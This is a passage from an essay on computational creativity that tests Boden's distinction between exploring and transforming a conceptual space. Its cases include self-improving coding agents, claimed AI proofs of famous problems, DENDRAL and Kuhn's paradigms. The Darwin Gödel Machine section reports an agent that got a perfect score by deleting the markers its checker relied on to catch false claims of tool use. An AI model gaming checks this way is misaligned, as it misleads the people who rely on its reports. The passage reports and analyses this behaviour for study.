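Wiggins wanted the value rules E to be independent of the membership rules R, but the scorers used here usually combine the two. Georgiev and colleagues say that an illegal arrangement in the cylinder problem would score minus infinity. FunSearch's fixed procedure never adds a point that would complete a line.

Giving every invalid candidate a score of minus infinity makes sense when the aim is to solve a stated problem, since a set that contains a line is not a cap set. But it also rules out useful ideas that break the existing rules. A chemistry scorer that gave every ring minus infinity would have rejected benzene's ring structure, however well it explained the data.

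A fixed scorer could instead judge a proposal by how well it explains the data, whatever form the explanation takes, as chemists judged Kekulé's ring. Such a scorer is harder to write than a test for lines, and it gives a program more ways to score well without explaining the data.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve normally edits programs that a user gives it, although one of those programs helped cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Other systems edit themselves. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

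It begins with a simple coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have had few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's failed tasks and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
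4. The system tests the copy on coding tasks. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that does not help immediately may lead to one that does. The archive also protects the system from bad edits, because a broken copy just fails its test. EURISKO, by contrast, introduced bugs into its only running copy when it edited its control code.

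After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. The successful changes included viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, producing several solutions and choosing between them, and keeping a record of earlier attempts.

All of these are changes in T. The agent works through a coding task differently, but the set of permissible solutions is the same. The benchmark, which supplied E, stayed fixed. The language model's parameters and the rule for choosing parents, which were outside the code that the agents could edit, also stayed fixed.

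In a separate experiment, one agent still found a way to exploit its scorer. The researchers were trying to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and a checking program looked for special markers in the agents' records. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check had nothing to detect. EURISKO's H59 had raised its score in much the same way, by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

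### What the SWE-bench scores measure

SWE-bench takes real problems from software projects and uses the projects' tests to decide whether an agent has fixed them. The Darwin Gödel Machine used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 that people had checked, but the checkers missed many faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

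These faults do not explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same language model, with the same memory of the problems, and were scored on the same faulty tests. The size of the gain is less certain. The system ran at most 200 tasks per agent, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. It also chose the best of many agents by their scores on those tasks, which tends to favour lucky ones. The winning agent also improved on Polyglot, which is better evidence that it had not merely adapted to one set of tests.

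The score also measures how well an agent fixes software, not how well it improves itself. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at the first would be better at the second, since modifying an agent is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2025) questioned this because an agent with a high score may produce descendants with low scores. Its system therefore judges an agent's promise by its descendants' scores. This changes which agents are chosen to produce new ones, but the scores still come from a benchmark, and people designed the new selection rule.

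*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, goes further by letting an agent edit the procedure it uses to propose and make its changes. The system can therefore change how it looks for better search methods, as Lenat had wanted EURISKO to do. In the main experiments, people still chose the tasks and the scoring method. If an agent could also edit the scorer, it could raise its score much more easily that way than by learning to program.

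## Solving an open problem and changing the concepts used to solve it

An automatic scorer shows whether a program has solved the problem that somebody set it, but not whether the solution gave anyone a new way to think. News reports tend to run together three different achievements:

- **An answer** settles an open question.
- **A method** is a technique that other people can use on other questions.
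- **A concept**, in the sense that matters here, changes which questions people ask.

For example, mathematicians could estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and they wanted to know how far the true count strays from the estimate. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that this depends on where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all the zeroes, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Nobody could have asked whether this was true before Riemann linked primes to the zeroes, so his contribution was a concept. A proof of the hypothesis would answer the question, whether or not it introduced a new concept.

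In Wiggins's terms, an answer to an open problem is usually an idea that the membership rules R already allowed, and a method is a search rule T that people can pass on. A new concept is the most likely of the three to change R, though it may also lie within the space R already defined, as prime numbers did in AM.

### The Robbins conjecture

William McCune's computer proof of 1996 is a clean case of an answer without a new concept. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define it. If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The remaining one is:

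n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is easy to check in Boolean algebra, where "not (not A or not B)" means "A and B". The left side therefore means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is true exactly when x is true. It is much harder to determine whether every system that obeys the three equations also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, worked on the question without settling it. Steve Winker later made it more manageable by finding simpler conditions that would be enough to make such a system Boolean, such as the existence of two elements c and d for which c + d = c.

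McCune, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, gave the problem to his program EQP, which derives new equations from old ones by substituting equals for equals. After about eight days, EQP had derived what Winker's result required, so the answer to Robbins's question was yes.

Every line of the proof is an equation in the original symbols, and the rules of substitution allowed each step from the start. EQP's techniques for handling sums were reusable, but people had devised them. The mathematician Louis Kauffman later translated the proof into a notation of nested boxes so that people could follow it. The proof gave mathematicians one more way to define Boolean algebra, and they went on asking the same questions about it.

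### A breakdown in the equations for fluids

General-purpose language models now answer questions far more famous than Robbins's. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can have a "blowup", in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Clay's official statement of the problem allows a blowup to involve an outside force, such as stirring.

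In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking as it spins faster. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

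The Clay Mathematics Institute had listed a blowup as an acceptable answer in 2000, so the answer broke no rule. Anything transformational would have to be in the 166-page proof, which mathematicians have had trouble understanding. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, complained that the paper does not separate the important parts from the routine ones, but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

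Given these comments, the evidence so far supports only the claim that the problem was solved. The methods could still be new, because a badly written proof could contain a valuable technique that nobody has noticed yet.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Gómez-Serrano said that the code compiled and that mathematicians generally accepted the result. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper for new ideas may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

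### Hundreds of results at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that they contain 706 significant results. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 by *Quanta Magazine*, which said that most came from a single prompt. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and *The Next Web* reported that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors.

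A Lean file also needs checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about one:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the original problem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the statement it claims to prove?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that checks the logic?

Torres reports that as of 12 November, nobody had run the relevant tests on many of the October results. The total of 722 therefore counts manuscripts rather than confirmed theorems, and it does not measure how many contain a method that others could use.

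Later in October OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof stands, computer scientists have reason to look for fast algorithms they had assumed did not exist. An answer can therefore change which questions people ask, even without a new concept. But computer scientists had always called the limit a hypothesis, so a faster algorithm would have contradicted their expectations without changing the rules for what counts as an algorithm.

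Another result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a rigorous mathematical foundation. This is half of another Clay problem. The other half, which the proof does not address, is to show that the theory has no massless particles.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme and thought that ten people like him could have finished it by the 1990s. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. In Boden's terms, his account describes a very long exploration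 using an approach that Balaban had already laid out.

There is some evidence against that reading. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes Clay's problem statement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. In the statement, Witten and Arthur Jaffe wrote that known methods could probably be extended to construct the theory in a finite space, but that no method of the time suggested how to let that space grow without limit. Woit interprets OpenAI's claim as covering the unlimited case. If he is right, the proof solves a part of the problem that two experts once saw no way to solve, and it may do so with a new method. Checking this would require the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released when its committee of physicists accepted the result in November.

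### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no written proof. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof. The proof is therefore better verified than a second result he announced that day with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force.

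| Result | Who checked what, by late November 2026 | What readers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Outside mathematicians compiled the Lean code | A written proof that matches the code |
| Yang–Mills existence | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI compared the Lean statement with the problem | The written proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Nobody outside the team had reported a full check | A file of numerical data for a key step |
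| Riemann hypothesis | Lean's developers and library maintainers certified the statement and the proof | Any readable proof |

Alpöge's short note gives some idea of how the argument works. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used multiplicity, which measures how strongly a function vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 2)³ has multiplicity three at x = 2 because the function and its first two derivatives are zero there, but its third derivative is not. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because a number like 12 can't be differentiated.

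Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each link imitates a small amount of multiplicity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude proposed the length of the chain, which is about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

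Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain of theta lifts and Claude with its length. Alpöge's own account is less definite. He says that he chose the approach, which combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and that those ideas "led us" to consider chaining theta lifts. He says Claude then made dozens of striking contributions. His division of the credit is provisional because, as he admits, he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

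Mathematicians disagree less about novelty than about whether he should have released the proof in this form. Nobody has studied it well enough to say much about its ideas:

- Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres.
- Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile says that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports his comparison with the Rosetta Stone.
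- Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the release does not answer it at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects his and other reactions.

Nuccio and Pasten both describe something close to combinational creativity on an enormous scale. Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI, had allowed for this in March when he said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. His remark does not show that the proof must contain new mathematics, because it was a prediction and a new connection would also satisfy it.

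*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compared Alpöge to someone who takes the right book off the shelf in a library of every possible book, an image he borrowed from Daniel Litt. As with programs written in Python, the space that matters is the one mathematicians work in, not everything that somebody could write down, so the image doesn't show that the discovery was pure exploration.

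### Who supplied the ideas?

The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how hard it can be to trace an idea once several people and models have worked on a problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related equations, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it began its own attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of Clay's problems.

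Buckmaster told NPR that he believed OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. If the agents found a similar plan independently, it was P-creative, but if the pair's approach reached them, their achievement was to complete a difficult argument from someone else's plan.

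A similar dispute arose in biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had found the system and recognised that it was worth studying before Claude became involved, though Claude could still have helped to explain it. Neither account suggests that biologists had to change their idea of what an enzyme is, so the dispute is about who deserves credit for a finding of an ordinary type.

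### A program told to change the rules

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) have tried to build the change of rules into the system itself. *Universe of Thoughts* turns each of Boden's three kinds of creativity into a procedure for a language model. The combinational procedure borrows a mechanism from a distant field, and the exploratory one makes local changes to an existing solution.

The transformational procedure divides a problem into fixed requirements, H, and changeable assumptions, R. The model proposes new assumptions, R′, and then looks for a solution that satisfies both H and R′. It keeps a change only if the task stays the same and essentially as hard, and the change makes a different region of solutions available.

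The three tasks were to design a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge, to design an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand, and to find ways of bringing different social groups into contact. As an illustration that is not from the paper, a designer of the bridge policy might require that cars never meet head-on and assume that they cross in order of arrival. The procedure could drop the assumption and let cars cross in groups, but it had to keep the requirement.

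The Universe of Thoughts procedures and the ordinary methods all used GPT-4o, an old model. Each method produced ten solutions per task. Ten PhD students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness, and the creativity score is the average of the two ratings.

| Method | Bridge | Electricity | Social contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational procedure | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory procedure | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
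| Combinational procedure | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Best ordinary method | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, for reference | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, for reference | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The transformational procedure came first on two tasks, though its lead on the bridge task was small given only ten solutions. It ranked only sixth of seven methods on 100 tasks that involved proposing scientific hypotheses, which used a smaller model. There it won 17.3% of its comparisons, against 32.7% for the exploratory procedure. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani found that the model often chose a meaningful change of assumption but then failed to work out its consequences.

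A language model chose the full procedure over a version that could not change the rules 54.2% of the time, so changing the rules seems to have helped slightly.

None of these scores measures transformation, because a solution can be novel and useful without breaking any of the old assumptions. A more direct test would check each finished solution against the original R and count those that R had excluded. Even this test would cover only the assumptions in one statement of a problem, not the rules of a whole field. Sending cars across a bridge in groups would be a tweak by Boden's standard, because traffic engineers have no rule against it.

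### Reconstructing Einstein's path

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, *How are scientific concepts birthed?*, deals with a change that nobody would call a tweak. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that time is the same for everyone. The paper follows the historian John Norton's account of how Einstein could have given up that assumption by thinking about starlight. It attaches a label to each expression, and has rules for passing labels on:

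1. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had defined a "local time", t′ = t − ux/c². Here u is the Earth's speed, x is position along its path and c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience, so it gets the label "artificial".
2. The paper writes light from a star overhead as a wave, f(ωt − ky), where y is height, ω gives the frequency and k equals ω/c. Replacing t with t′ gives f(ωt − kux/c − ky). Whatever comes from something artificial is artificial too, so the new wave has the same label.
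3. The extra term tilts the wave by about u/c. The Earth moves at 30 km a second and light at 300,000, so the tilt is one part in 10,000, or about 20 seconds of arc. Astronomers observe this tilt, so the same wave also deserves the label "empirical".
4. A rule for concept change lets the wave keep both labels.
5. A final rule carries both labels back to t′. Local time is now partly empirical.

Einstein could then take local time to be simply time. Since t′ depends on u, time would differ between observers in relative motion.

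The program had to find a sequence of eight such steps from Lorentz's view to Einstein's. The researchers compared three ways of searching over 150 runs. A method based on probabilities did best when hints restricted the search, but it rarely succeeded without them. Adding a neural network made the search without hints far more efficient.

People supplied nearly everything of interest, including Lorentz's formula, the observation, the two labels and the rules for moving them. They also supplied the conclusion, because they counted a run as a success when it reached Einstein's view. The step from "partly empirical" to "relative" appears in the paper's explanation but not in its formal rules. The program found a path between two points in a space that people had defined, which is exploration even though the path represents a transformation.

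The rule that carries labels backwards is also unreliable. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, so the same reasoning would imply that those circles were partly real. The paper presents its rules as sources of plausible guesses that may be wrong, which is fair. But choosing to trust the inference about time and not the one about circles was a large part of the discovery, and the rules don't help with that choice.

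### The closest case

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to Boden's transformational creativity. It is the only one of these results in which a named new device, the chain that stands in for multiplicity, seems to let mathematicians do something they did not know how to do before. The proof may also be an example of models producing methods that others reuse. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method, though the timeline alone does not show how much he used that result.

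Lean's certificate can't show whether a proof changed the conceptual space. Lean accepts only proofs that follow fixed rules of logic, so if R is those rules, every certified proof was already in the space. It is more useful to treat the space as the set of objects and questions that number theorists work with. They can enlarge this space without changing the logic by defining something new and proving theorems about it.

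A readable proof would show whether the chain is a new kind of object or a clever use of existing theta lifts. Alpöge has promised to write one and expects most of the present argument to turn out to be unnecessary. If a simpler proof doesn't need the chain, it was probably only an aid to finding the first proof. But if number theorists keep the chain and start asking what else has one, it will have changed the questions they ask as well as answering one. Determining whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it would then require their exchanges.

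## Whether exploration and transformation can be told apart

Boden wrote in 2009 that there is "no clear-cut distinction" between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. On her view, if number theorists one day decide that Alpöge's chain of theta lifts transformed their conceptual space, they will be relying on a distinction that isn't sharp.

By Boden's definition, any rule change, however trivial, makes some structure possible that was impossible before, so strictly speaking every rule change is a transformation. She thought it best to count superficial changes as exploration, since even the average Sunday painter makes slight changes to the style they learned. But somebody then has to judge whether each change is superficial or fundamental.

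### When tweaks add up

In her 1994 summary, Boden compared a tweak to opening the door of an unvisited room in an existing house, and a transformation to suddenly building a new house of a different kind. The comparison works for extreme cases, but her own history of Western harmony shows why it is hard to apply to the ones in between:

1. At first, a piece of music began in its home key, stayed there and ended there.
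2. Composers began to allow a few changes of key within a piece, but only between closely related keys.
3. The changes became more frequent and more daring. By the late nineteenth century there might be many in a single bar, and only the beginning and end of a piece showed what its home key was.
4. Schoenberg dropped the home key.

Boden treats the earlier steps toward atonality as tweaks and the last, Schoenberg's, as a transformation. His music is certainly a transformation compared with the earliest tonal music, but the rule he removed governed little more than the opening and closing bars by the 1890s.

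Biological evolution raises the same difficulty. Boden says that few if any individual mutations count as transformations, yet over a vast period they have produced entirely new kinds of body. Similarly, someone who examined a long run of an evolutionary program one edit at a time might find only tweaks, even if the last version broke rules that the first one obeyed. Anyone judging whether the run was transformational therefore has to specify which two versions they are comparing.

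### Could anyone prove Boden wrong?

Graeme Ritchie looked for a way to test Boden's claim that the highest form of creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. In *The transformational creativity hypothesis* (2006), he concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support claims that an experiment could disprove. He didn't think this prevented anyone from writing creative programs.

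If a critic of Boden cites a great discovery that came from exploration, a defender can describe the old space more narrowly, so that the discovery falls outside it and counts as transformation. The critic can also describe the space more broadly, so that any transformation the defender cites counts as exploration. Unless they agree on a description of the space beforehand, no discovery can count against either view.

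Ritchie also listed five things that people should be able to do with a conceptual space. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, give them as follows:

- locate an idea in the space
- rate how similar two ideas are
- work out a definition of the space from examples
- generate a new idea from existing ones
- revise the definition to admit a new idea.

Exploration and transformation are hardest to tell apart when the rules of a field have to be inferred from examples. Suppose the only carbon skeletons that chemists have described are chains of one, two, three and four atoms. The rule "no rings" fits these examples, and so does the rule "no rings or branches". The branched skeleton of isobutane then counts as exploration under the first rule and as transformation under the second. Since the rules of most fields are unwritten, people usually have to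 infer them this way, and the examples nearly always fit more than one set of rules.

### Dartnall and Thornton

Terry Dartnall objects that a potter or a sculptor doesn't assemble ready-made elements, which also affects this question. He thinks Boden should revise her account of generative systems to fit such work, though he can't say what a system without basic elements would be like. Boden had already agreed with him that calling Verdi's *Requiem* a combination of notes explains nothing about its originality, and replied that music and plots are complex structures. Dartnall then asked what the elements and rules of those structures are, and she didn't say in the second edition of her book.

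Scientific theories have elements and rules, but it can be unclear which rules belong to a theory. Dartnall suggests that Newtonian physics makes it impossible for light waves to bend. But at the start of the nineteenth century, the astronomer Johann von Soldner used Newton's laws to calculate how much the Sun would bend a ray of light, which he treated as a stream of particles. He got about half the value that Einstein later predicted. So whether Newtonian physics allows light to bend depends on whether the theory includes the assumption that light is a wave.

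Chris Thornton of the University of Sussex writes in *How thinking inside the box can become thinking outside the box* that programmers can interpret Boden's distinction in several ways when they try to apply it, and may therefore miss its practical value. He proposes expressing the distinction in numbers, as a continuum.

In *Generative Creativity*, his University of Sussex lecture notes, Thornton also asks whether exploration and transformation are variants of one process. Transforming a space involves building new concepts, and building concepts involves exploring. He distinguishes two ways to build a concept: grouping existing concepts into a class, as "hearts" groups 13 of the cards in a pack, and joining them into a whole, as two queens make a pair. Repeating these operations builds further concepts from the new ones, and Thornton suspects that exploration and transformation may both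 emerge from this.

AM is a good example of how exploration and transformation can share a mechanism, since it reached prime numbers by repeating a few simple operations. But the results still differ, because exploration stays within the existing rules and transformation changes them. Placing both on a continuum is more helpful, because we can then ask how large a change was instead of whether it was a transformation. People still have to choose which rules to measure.

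### Forbidden or overlooked?

Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, want to keep transformation as a kind of creativity but drop exploration. They write that exploratory creativity is "just exploration", which amounts to the search and optimisation that engineers have studied for over a century. They find that only 37 of the conference's 755 papers from 2010 to 2025 discuss transformational creativity in any depth.

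In their view, people need transformation because their thinking is limited. Working memory is small, so people who look only at ideas close to those already found get stuck, and bias keeps them from seeing other promising directions. A new way of thinking about the problem lets them find more distant ideas.

Luke and Cronin describe this with probabilities. A thinker's "topology" gives the chance of finding each idea next, given the ideas found so far. A thinker who gets stuck searches for a better topology, judges it by the value and novelty of the ideas it has led to, and then returns to the original problem. Their model has no membership rules. They say a ring was never invalid for Kekulé, "just too unusual a solution for him to likely see".

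This makes transformation a change in the search rules, T. By that standard, EURISKO and the coding agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine transformed their spaces. A novice who learns to hold a golf club as if it were a bird, one of Luke and Cronin's own examples, does too. They accept that this makes transformation common, but the term then no longer distinguishes an idea that a field's rules exclude from one that somebody merely failed to think of.

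A thought experiment separates exploration from transformation. If a colleague had suggested a ring to Kekulé a week before his dream, and he had answered that carbon atoms don't join up that way, then a rule excluded the ring. If he had seen at once that a ring was possible, he had only overlooked it. Programmers can run this experiment on a program by giving it the finished idea. Adam could not have represented the statement that a gene controls an enzyme, but the Traveller rules would have allowed EURISKO a fleet of 96 small ships from the start.

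Luke and Cronin concede that these human limits may be far weaker in computers, in which case creative processes might be of little use to them. A program may therefore not need a change of viewpoint that a person needs, just as a search that could try everything did not need Pappus's.

### DENDRAL and the missing rings

DENDRAL ought to be an easy case, because its rules were completely explicit. Stanford researchers began it in the mid-1960s to help chemists identify organic molecules. A chemist often knows which atoms a compound contains but not how they are joined. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules with a beam of electrons and records the fragments. DENDRAL listed the possible structures and used this record to suggest which was right.

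The name DENDRAL comes from geneticist Joshua Lederberg's "dendritic algorithm". Given a chemical formula, the algorithm lists every distinct way of joining the atoms that obeys the rules of valence, which set how many bonds each kind of atom forms. The original version produced only molecules without rings.

For example, the formula C₃H₆ fits two molecules: propene, a chain of three carbon atoms with one double bond, and cyclopropane, a triangle of carbon atoms with single bonds. The original algorithm could list only propene. Given C₆H₆, the formula of benzene, it could list various chains but not benzene itself. Kekulé had been in roughly the same position a century earlier, before he proposed that benzene is a ring.

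The programmers later added rings. *Exhaustive Generation of Cyclic and Acyclic Isomers* (Masinter, Sridharan and colleagues, 1973) describes a program that lists every molecule with a given formula, including those with rings. One difficulty was avoiding listing the same molecule twice. A chain can be read from either end, but a ring of six different atoms can be read from any of the six in either direction, which gives 12 descriptions of one molecule. Masinter and colleagues designed their program so that it never produced the duplicates.

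Lederberg and his colleagues never believed that rings were impossible. The *Interim Report to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, an early account of the method, defines the task as listing all connected graphs that obey the rules of valence, and mentions that cyclic structures will come later. Whether adding rings counts as exploration or transformation therefore depends on which space we mean.

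| Description of the space | Was cyclopropane in it before? | What did adding rings change? |
|---|---|---|
| Every molecule the original algorithm could produce | no | the membership rules, R |
| Every connected graph that obeys the rules of valence | yes | only the search rules, T |
| Every molecule that chemists of the 1960s accepted | yes | nothing |

All three descriptions are reasonable. On the first, adding rings transformed DENDRAL's space in the same way that Kekulé transformed chemistry. On the third, cyclopropane was a routine find that any student could have looked up. It is easier to say who made the change than which kind of creativity it was, since on every description the change was made by people rather than the program. Boden included this work among her examples of exploration, which is right for a program that only applies the rules it has.

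### Did Meta-DENDRAL enlarge its space?

DENDRAL depended on chemists for rules about how molecules break up in the spectrometer. A later addition, Meta-DENDRAL, found such rules itself by searching for patterns in records of compounds with known structures. If molecules of a certain type kept breaking at one place, it looked for a smaller group of atoms near the break and proposed that other molecules containing this group would break there too.

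Meta-DENDRAL discovered previously unsuspected rules for several families of organic molecules. Some of its proposals were wrong, but even those were plausible because chemists had built so much theory into the program. Boden says that it both explored its conceptual space and enlarged that space by adding the new rules.

Whether she is right again depends on how the space is described. A rule about where a molecule breaks doesn't make any new molecule possible, so the space of molecules stayed the same. But the new rules let DENDRAL draw conclusions about families of molecules that it couldn't have drawn before, so its space of possible conclusions grew. Meta-DENDRAL enlarged that space by exploring another, the space of rules of a form that chemists had chosen. Adam similarly searched through statements that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme.

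Boden's discussion of a different program, which learned to diagnose soybean diseases, suggests that she needs more than two categories. The program learned from examples of sick plants, each described by a fixed list of features, and found better ways of using those features than the expert who had taught it. Boden says that programs of this type can restructure their space but can't change its dimensions, because they use only the features on the list. She therefore describes one program that restructured its space, another that enlarged it, and EURISKO, which in her view transformed it. These distinctions are already close to Thornton's continuum.

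### Fixing the space by community and date

One fix is to define the space by what a particular community accepted at a particular date. "Was a ring possible?" then becomes "Would organic chemists have accepted a ring in 1864?" This selects the third row of the DENDRAL table and gives the sensible answer that cyclopropane was already known. A discovery also no longer counts as transformational merely because a programmer left something out.

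Someone still has to find out what the community accepted. Textbooks and referees' reports help, but experts may disagree about whether a shared belief is a rule. It is unclear, for example, whether the belief that islands of DNA take tails only from phages in their own cell counts as a rule.

Asking scientists what their rules forbid may not help much either. Jaksland points out in *Teaching scientific creativity through philosophy of science* that people immersed in a framework rarely think of anything that violates it, so they don't check each new idea against a list of rules.

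A community's space also leaves out changes inside one mind or program, which Boden wanted to count. The simplest solution is to give two verdicts, one for the program's space and one for the field's. Writing down both spaces before seeing the result would keep people from adjusting the descriptions to suit it.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Jaksland suggests a fuller description of what a scientific community accepts by identifying a conceptual space with a paradigm, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for the framework that members of a field share. Kuhn called most research "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm. Occasionally a scientific revolution replaces the paradigm. Normal science corresponds to exploration and revolution to transformation.

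Jaksland's example of exploration is the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted from the known bodies, but the pull of an unknown planet could explain the difference. Astronomers calculated where that planet had to be, pointed a telescope there and found it. The discovery was a major success, and it left Newton's theory unchanged.

Astronomers found Neptune by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. They later tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from predictions. They searched for the supposed planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it wasn't there. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The two problems had looked alike, and nobody could tell beforehand that one called for exploration and the other for transformation.

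Kuhn's word "paradigm" was hardly precise, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 different uses of it in his book. He later divided the framework into four components:

- **Symbolic generalisations** are laws such as F = ma.
- **Models** include beliefs about what exists, and useful pictures such as gas molecules as tiny billiard balls.
- **Values** include accuracy and simplicity.
- **Exemplars** are the solved problems from which students learn the field.

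Jaksland sorts transformations by which components they change. Copernicus, for example, changed a model by putting the Sun at the centre, but he kept many of Ptolemy's methods and principles. This classification is more useful than saying only that a space has "changed", because people can use it to see which part to examine. It also makes clear that a scientific revolution does not always need a new equation.

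However, the components don't match Wiggins's three sets of rules. Jaksland counts a change of values as transformation, and cites the proposal that physicists should care less about a theory's beauty and more about prediction. Wiggins would class that as a change in the value rules, E, which doesn't affect which theories are permissible. So two careful people could agree on all the facts and still classify the change differently.

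The components also don't show how large a change has to be to count as transformation. In early quantum mechanics, physicists revised the central equation for the hydrogen atom several times, to allow for the motion of the nucleus, the electron's spin and the effects of relativity. Each revision kept most of the surrounding theory. Jaksland says that the relativistic revision could count as the first move towards a new paradigm, relativistic quantum mechanics. As with the changes of key in music, nothing in the revision itself shows that it mattered more than the others.

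### Counting what depends on a rule

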